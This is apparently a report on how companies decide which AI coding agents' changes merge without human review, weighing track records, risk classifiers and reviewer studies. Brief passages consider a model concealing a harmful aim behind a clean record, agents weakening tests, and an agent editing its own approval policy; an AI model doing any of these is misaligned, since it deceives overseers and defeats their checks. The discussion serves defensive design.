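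An agent's merge record may also reflect who was running it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), attributes of the submitter were the strongest group of predictors of merging for both human and agent pull requests. The user who opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. When users merge their own agents' pull requests, a high merge rate may show only that they were satisfied with the work.

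Outcomes after the merge are a better test. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes in popular GitHub projects for 90 days and compared their revert rate with a human baseline of 11.5%.

| Agent | Changes followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan's conclusion that vendor identity is "the variable that matters" need not contradict Yu and colleagues, because large differences between averages can be of little help in predicting individual changes. Based on Kraishan's counts, ranking agents' changes by product alone would predict reverts with an AUC of only about 0.59.

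Even the averages are uncertain. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the message of a later commit to the file it had changed most mentioned a revert. In a busy file, some of those commits may have undone somebody else's work. People also chose which agent to use for each task, so Codex may have had easier work.

*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged changes came from the same agent that made the original change. A record that only counts merges would score a faulty change and its repair as two successes. A better record would link the repair to the original change and count one fault.

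Chowdhury and colleagues proposed learning from agents' past performance, but the evidence here does not directly test that idea. Yu and colleagues' model can learn an agent's average merge rate from its name, and Pansuriya and colleagues use no measure of past performance. Neither study tests whether an agent's recent reverts or incidents predict problems with its next change.

### After a model update

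A company can replace the model behind a coding agent while the product's name and record stay the same. The new model may be better on average but lose abilities that a team relied on. Yang and colleagues tested upgrades of the automated reviewers in CRBugBench and counted as regressions the faults that the old model had found and the new one missed. Some upgrades improved the overall score but had regressions of up to 8.9%, while upgrading to Opus 5 brought regressions of at most 1.2%. Some of these losses may be chance, since the same model can find different faults on two runs. The test also covers only reviewing, so the figures may not hold for writing code.

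An update can change a model's behavior as well as its skill. When Yang and colleagues ran reviews in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 averaged 0.1 helper agents per review and Opus 5 averaged nine, which sharply increased the cost.

The safest response to an update is to discard the record, but that throws away useful information if the versions are similar. A team could instead keep the old record at reduced weight. In the earlier example, 200 clean merges lowered the estimated incident rate from 1% to 0.33%. If the team gives each of those merges a quarter of its original weight after an update, they count as 50 merges, and the estimate rises to 1 ÷ 150, or 0.67%. The right discount depends on how similarly successive versions have behaved on the team's own code.

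Replaying old tasks is a quicker way to learn about a new version. *Soei* (2026) proposes giving agents autonomy at five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it within a set policy. An agent earns each level separately for each class of task, and loses it automatically if replayed tasks or evidence from production show that it has got worse, for example after a model upgrade. Replays can produce results within hours, but they reveal only the kinds of failure that the old tasks can expose.

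Without replays, a small team may never collect enough merges from one model before the next one arrives. Opus 5 came five months after Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.8 in between. Suppose a team gets a new model only every five months and, like Kraishan, waits 90 days before counting a merge as clean. When the next model arrives, only the merges from the first two months count. At Bashi AI's pace, that is about 570 merges. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.53%.

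### Harder work than before

A record also becomes misleading when the agent moves on to different work, as happens whenever a team rewards a good record with more responsibility. Suppose an agent causes incidents in 0.1% of its changes to tests and documentation and in 2% of its changes to payment code. If 95% of its changes are to tests and documentation, its overall incident rate is about 0.2%. If the team responds to this low rate by raising the share of payment changes to half, the overall rate rises to just over 1%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of work.

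In a case described by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Codex's success on a small change was poor evidence of how it would do on bigger ones. Codex submitted a narrow change to the test settings of Kiln, an open-source project, and it merged within about a day. Of two later, more ambitious pull requests, one took two weeks and several revisions to merge, and the other closed unmerged after about five weeks. The developer wrote of the unmerged one that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot".

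*Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that adapts to this difference. It records which commands and plans a developer approves, rejects or corrects, then asks for less supervision on work where the developer has come to trust it and more on unfamiliar work. This is better than using one permission level for everything. However, approvals show only what a developer was willing to allow, which may include work they didn't check.

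### Good conduct on purpose

A record can also mislead because someone built it up to abuse it later. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful changes. The project's maintainer had little time, other accounts pressed for more help, and Jia Tan gradually gained the right to merge changes and publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that could let attackers run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Most systems had not yet installed the new versions.

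The attack included more than two years of good contributions, so they were no evidence against it. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Honest contributors and patient attackers both submit clean changes, so a clean record barely changes the odds of an attack. The formulas for incident rates don't cover this case, because they assume that past and future changes come from the same process.

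A coding agent's record would be equally uninformative if its model concealed a harmful aim, or if an attacker took over an account or prompt template that a team had come to trust. An attacker could also use agents to build a record much faster, and starting with a cautious estimate only slows this down. In the score for shared notes, a hundred agent upvotes would raise the approval rate to 95.5%, though that system limits each identity to one vote per note.

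Protection therefore has to include limits that apply regardless of the agent's record. Developers seem to want such limits. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 66% of responses about granting agents more autonomy included a request for reliability, and 59% included a request for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes.

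Reviewing every code change might not have been enough in the XZ case. The script that activated the backdoor was in the published release files but not in the project's repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository's changes would not have seen it. A team that lets agents publish releases has to check the release files as well as the merged code.

### Inspecting less after good results

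Manufacturers have adjusted inspection to past results for decades. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan in which an inspector checks every item until i in a row are good. The inspector then checks only a random fraction f of items, and returns to checking everything after finding a defect. Dodge's skip-lot plan of 1955 applies the same idea to whole batches. If a steady proportion p of items is defective and the inspector never misses a defect, the long-run share that the inspector checks is

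f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The table shows the result when i is 100 and f is 10%, assuming the manufacturer repairs or replaces every defective item the inspector finds.

| Defective before inspection | Share inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

Nobody needs to know the defect rate in advance, because the amount of inspection depends on the inspection results. The plan leaves no more than about 1.1% of items defective on average, whatever the original defect rate, as long as that rate is steady.

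Inspection standards for batches add a stricter level and relax inspection more slowly than they tighten it. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-105E, inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection if two of five consecutive batches fail, and return to normal after five passes in a row. They may switch to reduced inspection after ten consecutive passes if production is steady and defects are few enough. One failed batch or irregular production ends reduced inspection. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer can stop accepting deliveries until the supplier improves the process.

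The rule about irregular production suits coding agents well because a model update is that kind of interruption. A team could return to normal review after every update, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Code reviewers miss defects, but the plan assumes that inspectors catch them all. In the earlier cost example, human reviewers caught only 36% of the faults that the automated reviewer had missed. At that rate, if 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers find faults in only 1.8% of the changes they read. This makes the agent look much better than it is, so under the plan they read 41% of changes instead of the 95% they would read if they caught every fault. About 4.3% of merged changes are then faulty, compared with 0.25% under perfect inspection.

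Code changes are also less independent than manufactured items. A model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of changes before the first one causes an incident, and an update to the model can affect every agent in a company on the same day. Faults often appear long after the merge, while a factory inspector usually has the result before the batch ships.

Random checks are still worth keeping because they make it harder for an author to predict which changes will escape review, and they produce evidence about changes that nobody would otherwise have read. But they offer little protection against a single malicious change, because an inspector who checks 10% of changes has a 90% chance of not opening it.

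The plans also treat all items as interchangeable. Thousands of renames from one template nearly are, so a team could reasonably review fewer of them after a long clean run. But edits to the billing formula are not interchangeable, and they are also too rare. The threshold for them in the earlier example was 0.14%, and showing a fault rate below that with 95% confidence would take about 2,100 clean edits, more than any company makes to its billing formula.

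## How do companies already decide which changes people must review?

Edits to a billing formula are too rare to build up a track record, but a company can list its billing code and require a person to review every change to it. Companies that allow unattended merges mostly combine lists like this with an AI model that judges the remaining changes. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system also uses the track record of the tool that produced the change. Meta described RADAR in May 2026, a month after Chowdhury and colleagues called for models that learn from past agent performance, and it is the closest published match to their proposal.

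### How RADAR decides

Adams and colleagues report that Meta's developers were each submitting 51% more changes than a year earlier, and they attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The changes people submitted had also doubled in length. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review, and the share reviewed within a day was falling.

RADAR begins by sorting changes by source. Some come from a fixed script that makes the same edit in many places, such as renaming a function. Meta reviews the script once, and its changes can then merge without further reading. Other scripts use a language model to write each edit, so their output varies and RADAR checks every change. A third source is RACER, a coding agent that works from runbooks, which are Meta's prompt templates for particular kinds of change. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a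 week, 59% of them without human revisions.

| Source of the change | What Meta checks about the source | Usual risk-score limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The script itself | None | No |
| Script that uses a language model | The script's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Runbook | Its record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% if trusted | Yes |
| Person | Job, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes |

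Fixed rules then exclude some changes, however safe they look. RADAR won't merge changes to open-source code, changes that need extra reviewers under another policy, or changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on accurate financial reporting. The billing edit would probably stop here because what customers owe ends up in a company's accounts, while the edit to the invoice list would probably continue.

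The next check uses the Diff Risk Score, Meta's model for predicting which changes will cause incidents. A change passes if it ranks among, for example, the safest 20% or 50% of changes. These limits are percentiles rather than probabilities, so the risk they allow depends on what other changes people and agents submit. If agents submitted many trivial edits and Meta recalculated the ranking, those edits would take up more of the safest half, and some ordinary changes that used to pass would fail. Many risky edits would instead let riskier changes pass. A threshold that a team derives from the costs of review and failure would stay the same in both cases.

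Each organization within Meta can set its own limits. One organization, called OrgA in the paper, effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer, although another passage lists the 20% and 50% limits for it. Some of RADAR's results may therefore come from changes that were never filtered by the score.

The AI reviewer classifies each part of the edit. Safe kinds include removing dead code, changing the formatting, and adding tests or logging. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes, slower code and large structural changes, and any one of these sends the change to a person. The reviewer must also give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a score of 8 turn out to be faulty, so the score shouldn't be read as an 80% chance of being right. In an experiment by Kudum and colleagues, models'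 stated probabilities varied considerably between identical requests, so some changes near the limit probably pass or fail by chance.

It is unclear how RADAR would treat the invoice edit, which changes what the program does. One passage requires every part of a change to belong to a safe kind, but another allows the reviewer to also pass functional changes it judges correct and low-risk. Under the looser rule, the outcome would depend on whether the reviewer considered the case of a customer with no invoices.

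An automated change that passes every check still waits for a while before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time. The wait does little harm when a change isn't urgent. But nobody has to look at the change, so a team shouldn't count the delay as human review.

### A record for each runbook

Meta lets a runbook's changes merge unattended only if, over the previous 60 days, they caused no production incidents and few were reverted or rejected by a person. The runbook must also have merged a minimum number of changes, so that it can't qualify on a few lucky ones. Adams and colleagues don't publish that minimum or the highest revert and rejection rates that Meta allows.

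Even a runbook that qualifies has a daily cap on unattended merges, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta raises the cap for runbooks with good records. The cap limits how many faulty changes a runbook can merge in a day if it starts repeating a mistake. Trusted runbooks also get the looser risk limit, which lets changes from the safest half merge unattended instead of only those from the safest fifth.

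Meta can also permanently block a runbook that has caused an incident or works on sensitive code. It excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to keep agents from changing tests without human oversight. This rule is crude, but it addresses a real problem, because an agent that weakens a test also weakens the evidence that its later changes are correct.

The requirement of zero incidents favors runbooks that merge few changes. Suppose one runbook merges 10,000 changes in 60 days and causes an incident in 1 of every 5,000 on average, while another merges 200 and causes an incident in 1 of every 500. The first runbook is ten times safer per change, but it has only a 14% chance of finishing the 60 days without an incident, compared with 67% for the second. An estimated incident rate that accounted for the number of merges would be a fairer measure.

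Another weakness is that the record becomes less informative once a runbook has earned Meta's trust. Until then, people review all of its changes, and their rejections show what they think of its work. Afterward, people mostly see the changes that RADAR has declined to merge, and evidence about the rest comes from reverts and incidents, which are rarer and take longer to appear. The published rule also does not require Meta to restart the record when it replaces the model behind RACER, although old results drop out after 60 days.

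Runbooks probably account for only a small part of what RADAR handles. RACER's 3,000 merges a week are about 600 per working day, while RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes on its busiest day. Most of RADAR's results must therefore come from scripts and people's own changes, for which Meta requires no 60-day record. This makes RADAR's results weak evidence about whether judging a coding agent by its record works.

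### When a person submits the change

Meta makes two decisions about changes that people submit. The first, which it calls verification, can allow the author to merge immediately and have a person review the change later. The second applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review at all. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

To qualify, an author must either have a suitable job, such as software engineer, or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must also be in an on-call rotation. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for 60 days. These conditions mean that someone who knows the system is available if the change fails, but they don't account for how often the author's earlier changes caused problems.

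Developers also use AI to write changes that they submit themselves, and RADAR can class these as human-written. Two similar edits by a language model can therefore face very different limits: the safest 5% if a developer submits the edit, and the safest 50% if a trusted runbook produces it. This difference is reasonable to the extent that a runbook repeats one narrow task, which makes its changes more predictable than a developer's.

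The 5% limit is only a default. Adams and colleagues report that 26.31% of changes recently passed verification, which would be impossible if a 5% limit applied to all of them. Either many organizations use looser limits or the figure leaves out changes that had already failed an earlier check.

### RADAR's results

Meta reports that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes at Meta and a fiftieth of the incident rate. With a sample this size, those differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. But RADAR is meant to pick out changes that are unlikely to fail, and that selection can explain much of the differences.

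Ranking alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. In the earlier test of the Diff Risk Score, the half of the changes that the model ranked safest had about an eighth of the other half's incident rate, although people had reviewed changes in both halves. RADAR narrows the selection further with its fixed rules and its list of safe kinds of change. The published ratios don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the AI reviewer catching faults and how much comes from easier changes. Separating the two would take an experiment that randomly assigned similar changes to different kinds of review.

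The ratios also look better because Meta calculated the revert and incident rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. Some of those may have merged later, after a person reviewed them, and others may never have merged and so couldn't have caused an incident. In the worst case, where every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, those changes would have just over half the revert rate of other changes and about 1/31 of the incident rate.

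Even so, the results help in deciding whether people should read these changes. If Meta's usual incident rate is still about 0.2%, as in its earlier data, 1/31 of that is roughly one incident per 15,500 merges. Human review could have prevented at most the incidents that happened, so at five minutes per change, reviewers would spend about 1,300 hours for each incident prevented, even if they caught every one. That might be worthwhile for a catastrophic failure, but not for an ordinary one. This estimate counts only incidents, not small faults that somebody later fixed quietly.

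A footnote supports the same conclusion. Its wording is garbled, but it seems to mean that experts went through all the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This would be a striking result, because people usually overestimate how easy a fault was to spot once they know about it. However, Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided.

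Meta also relaxed a risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes and that safety did not suffer. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their revert and incident ratios cover all reviewed changes without separating the periods before and after Meta relaxed the limit. Reverts could have doubled afterward without showing in the published figures. There was also no control group, and Meta was adding new sources and revising its rules at the same time.

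The paper reports that the median time from submitting a change to closing it fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but no duration can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would be a 77% reduction, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be a 70% reduction. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the time spent waiting for and undergoing review. Some of these reductions come from selection, because easy changes would have closed sooner than difficult ones even under human review.

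### GreenLight

RADAR excludes open-source code, so it can't approve changes to PyTorch, the machine-learning library that began at Meta. PyTorch (2026) announced plans to build an open-source version of RADAR in its May playbook for AI coding. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November an AI reviewer could approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

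The plan limits these approvals to changes by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the affected files. An outside contributor's pull request would not qualify, however small or safe it looked, and neither would a maintainer's change to a part of the library that someone else maintains. PyTorch says it only intends to speed up changes that are already easy to review, not to lower its standard for merging.

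This design is more cautious than RADAR's path for automated changes, which can run without a person. Under the playbook, maintainers who use AI as a substitute for typing should read every line, and as of May the project did not accept unreviewed AI-written code in its main repository. If maintainers follow those rules, a change that GreenLight approves has had one human reader instead of two, but the AI approval can't show whether the maintainer read it.

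### Classifiers at Anthropic and Vercel

The Claude Code team uses a classifier near the end of a series of checks to assign each change zero, one or two human reviewers. Several agents first look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A person must always review changes to certain paths, regardless of the classifier's result. Before merging, the team runs the checks again on the latest version of the code, because two changes that work separately can fail together.

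Wang and colleagues judge the process by how much human time it uses. They track how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for someone. They also track reverts and incidents to check that the process isn't letting more bad changes through.

The team's main result is that merges more than doubled between June and September 2026 while the share that were reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic reported these figures itself and had no comparison group, so better models or a habit of splitting work into smaller pull requests could have produced the same trend. The result is good evidence that the team's whole process coped with the extra volume. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier picks the right changes for people to review, because the figures don't separate changes that had no reviewer from those that had one or two.

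Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published that comparison for its own classifier. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, where people had approved over half without comment. Google's Gemini model now reads the title, description and edits of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication or infrastructure count as high risk, as does any pull request that changes 100 or more files. Changes to styling, documentation or tests count as low risk. Low-risk changes from trusted authors can merge without human review, but people must always approve changes to protected paths.

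The model must quote the lines that support its judgment before it gives a label. If it finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change "low". Vercel says it tuned the classifier to prefer unnecessary reviews to missed risks, but this default makes missed risks more likely when a danger isn't visible in the edited lines. The classifier rated 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could have merged without review unless they touched a protected path.

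Vercel introduced the system in three steps. For about three weeks, the classifier labeled changes without affecting them, while the team compared the labels with its own judgment. Engineers could then see the labels and report mistakes. Finally, low-risk changes started to merge without human review. The company had decided in advance to stop if reverts exceeded three times their usual rate of 1.7%, if rollbacks of deployed versions tripled, or if the engineers turned against the system.

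Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This is a fairer comparison than Meta's because both groups had the same label, but the changes' authors could choose to ask for a review and may have done so when they felt unsure. The numbers are also small. If the true revert rate were 0.39% in both groups, there would still be a 7% chance of no reverts among 671 changes. Vercel's upper bound on the revert rate for the unreviewed group is 0.6%, which is low enough to justify merging styling changes without human review, but not changes where a failure would do serious damage.

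Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident. It came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had rated high risk and a person had reviewed and approved. Escalating the right change to a person therefore does not guarantee that the incident will be prevented.

### Approval as a product

Companies can now buy this kind of system instead of building it. In 2025, GitHub promised in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers "will always own the merge button". Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators authorize Copilot to approve pull requests. An enterprise can forbid this everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, and GitHub cancels an approval when someone adds new commits.

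The list of paths works as an escalation policy. A team could let Copilot approve changes to the invoice pages but require a person to review changes to the billing code. This rule is easy to understand and audit, but it treats every edit to a file alike. A spelling correction in the billing code has to wait for a person, even though Copilot could approve a faulty formula in the invoice list on its own. The only other filter GitHub describes is Copilot's own assessment of the change.

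A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. If Copilot can also approve those pull requests, which neither announcement rules out, it could both write a change and give the only approval the change needs. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub had also removed a limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines on the changes Copilot could review. Automated reviewers miss more faults in large changes, so a team that enables approvals would benefit from setting its own limit, as Vercel does.

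Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, its Code Review product did not approve pull requests (InfoQ, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic added two agents to it, both in beta (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). PR Steward repairs failing tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to review comments, but doesn't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides whether a change may go ahead without human review, following a policy the team writes in a file.

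Anthropic compares this file to CODEOWNERS, a file that many projects already use to list who must review changes to which paths. The new policy can also use Code Review's findings and classifiers that the team describes in ordinary language. For example, a team could write that a person must approve any change to what a customer owes, wherever the code is. That would catch a billing calculation in an unexpected file, which a list of paths would miss. But a model has to interpret the team's description and will sometimes get it wrong, whereas matching a path is exact. The policy file is also in the same repository as the code, so a coding agent could propose edits to it. A team should therefore require a person to approve every change to the policy.

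Smaller vendors offer similar controls. Greptile approves a pull request only if its own review scores it 5 out of 5 and the risk is below a cap the customer sets. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* combines a risk score, policy files and AI reviewers' findings. It also uses the history of who has edited the code to choose a suitable reviewer, but not to estimate whether an agent's change is safe.

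Some companies that build or use such systems have published self-reported results. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that over 19% merge with no human reviewer. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the marketing software company Customer.io, where the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Having no incidents in 500 pull requests is compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.6%, three times the rate in Meta's earlier data for changes of all kinds.

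### What the systems use

The table compares the inputs to each decision. A dash means that no such input is known.

| System | Content of the change | File paths | Author | Track record | Cost settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Risk score and AI review | Excluded files and types of code | Person or automated source, job, experience | 60 days for each runbook | Risk limits for each organization |
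| GreenLight | AI review | Files the maintainer may approve | Maintainers only | – | – |
| Claude Code team | AI reviews and risk classifier | Some always need a person | – | – | – |
| Vercel | Risk classifier | Protected paths | Trusted authors only | – | Tuned to prefer unnecessary reviews |
| Copilot approvals | AI review | Paths that administrators allow | – | – | – |
| Claude Approvals | Review findings and the team's classifiers | Set in the policy file | – | – | – |

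All six systems consider the content of a change and the files it touches, which they can do even for an agent's first change. Only RADAR is known to also use the track record of the particular automated source that produced the change. Vercel and the Claude Code team track reverts to check the process as a whole, so they don't review a coding agent's work more closely when its changes often fail.

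None of the six is known to calculate its threshold from the cost of a review and the cost of a failure. Their designers account for these costs indirectly, by choosing a percentile, protecting a path or telling a model what counts as high risk. They don't have to estimate the cost of a rare failure this way, but it is hard to tell whether a limit is too strict or too loose. For example, Meta's move from the safest 25% to the safest 50% implies that the extra reviews weren't worth their cost, but the paper doesn't estimate that cost or the cost of the failures those reviews might have prevented.

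### More human sign-off after outages

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly asked for more human review in 2026, though it disputes much of the story. The first incident, in December 2025, disrupted one cloud service in one region and involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to The Stack, an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. Amazon says the safeguards it then added include mandatory peer review for access to production, the running service.

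The second case followed outages of Amazon's shopping site that left customers unable to check out or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 March that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had described the requirement in an email as part of new guardrails on how engineers use AI.

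Amazon disputes that AI-written code was to blame. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting about the outages. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Amazon confirms only the peer review for production access, which controls who can act on a running service, not which code changes may merge.

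The reported rule would also be an imprecise way to choose changes for review. It depends on the author's seniority and on whether AI helped, so a junior engineer's AI-assisted correction to the documentation would need a senior engineer's review, but a senior engineer's AI-assisted edit to a billing formula would not. If Amazon's account of the wiki is correct, a reviewer reading the code might not have caught the problem either, unless they already knew that the advice was out of date. Meta's rule for runbooks is a narrower response to an incident, because it stops unattended merging only for the runbook that caused the failure.

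## Does human review catch what automated review misses?

Requiring more human sign-off, as Amazon reportedly did, helps only if people find faults that the automated reviewer missed. The earlier examples assumed that people catch 36% of those faults, but Yang and colleagues got that figure by combining what people and the best model had found separately. In practice, a person often sees the automated review first, along with passing tests and a confidently worded description of the change. Any of these can affect how carefully the person checks the code.

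### What people do with agents' pull requests

Public data mostly show how active human reviewers are. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same GitHub repositories.

| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Had any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of those reviewed: AI reviewers only | 57.63% | 52.93% |
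| Of those reviewed: people only | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Human comments that were commands to an agent | 25.92% | 1.63% |

People took part in about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them, so by this measure both got about the same human attention. But a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands, such as telling an agent to fix a formatting error.

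The researchers classed another 65.53% of those comments as human review. That category includes every comment their keyword rules didn't place elsewhere, even "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They tried to separate such remarks from technical criticism, but the two overlapped too much. The share of comments that judge the code is therefore lower than 65.53%, by an unknown amount. Comment counts also can't show whether people found anything the automated reviewer missed. Testing that requires an experiment with known faults.

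### Starting from an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such an experiment with 29 experienced developers. They planted 48 problems in twelve short Java and Python programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. They told the developers that an AI had written this last review too. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

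| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of planted problems reported | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers wrote longer reviews with GPT-4's help but did not report more of the planted problems. The extra findings were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional findings 1.6 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. The planted problems that GPT-4 missed included a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. GPT-4's help made no statistically significant difference to the developers' time or confidence.

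GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended with about 50%, so they caught only about 14% of what GPT-4 had missed. Because developers could find half of the problems alone, they might have been expected to catch about half of the missed ones, which would have brought the total to 71%. In the earlier cost example, human review stopped being worthwhile when it caught less than about 28% of the problems that automated review missed.

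Tufano and colleagues' explanation is that the automated review drew developers' attention to the lines it mentioned. Developers commented mostly on those lines when they started from the automated review, and on more varied places when they worked from scratch. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 found the same easy problems that people would have found anyway. In either case, the person would add little.

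The result is only a rough guide, because a study with 24 reviews of each kind could easily miss a moderate benefit. Current models also find far more faults than GPT-4 did, though the faults they miss may also be harder for people to find. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted comments. That wouldn't save any time, but it would give the team two independent opinions.

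### Code that passes every check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for other evidence. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the resulting errors could spread through a review process. If an agent links a change to the wrong issue and the author accepts the link, other agents may summarize the change wrongly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

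That case is hypothetical, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people in a similar position. Each used a coding agent to write six Python functions. Two were correct, two failed the automated checks, and two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the checks but broke a requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. An escalated change often looks much like the functions with silent defects, because its tests pass and nothing points to a fault.

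Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have exposed most of the misses. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took.

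Success also varied with the task and the programmer's skill level. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a function that added up a member's charges, but only 8% in the hardest task. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

A recent failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The effect may be much smaller than this difference, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and overall detection was about 40% both before and after the visible failure. If the effect is real, it weakens the case for escalation, because a reviewer in the earlier example would read about 150 sound changes for each fault, and the extra care would usually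 fade before the next one.

The 39% is not a good estimate of what professional reviewers would catch. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and they oversaw an agent they had instructed themselves, in code they had never seen. An engineer who has maintained a billing system for years should do better on changes to that system.

### A better reviewer for risky changes

Meta has tried to improve human review by choosing reviewers more carefully. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments on changes with a high Diff Risk Score.

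The first lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half went through Meta's usual review. For the other half, Meta automatically added a recommended reviewer. Authors who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer, or from another highly recommended one, saw a warning. They could continue after giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, or clear the risk flag by adding a safeguard, such as a switch to turn the change off.

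| Outcome | Relative difference from usual review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk limit | +9.56% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

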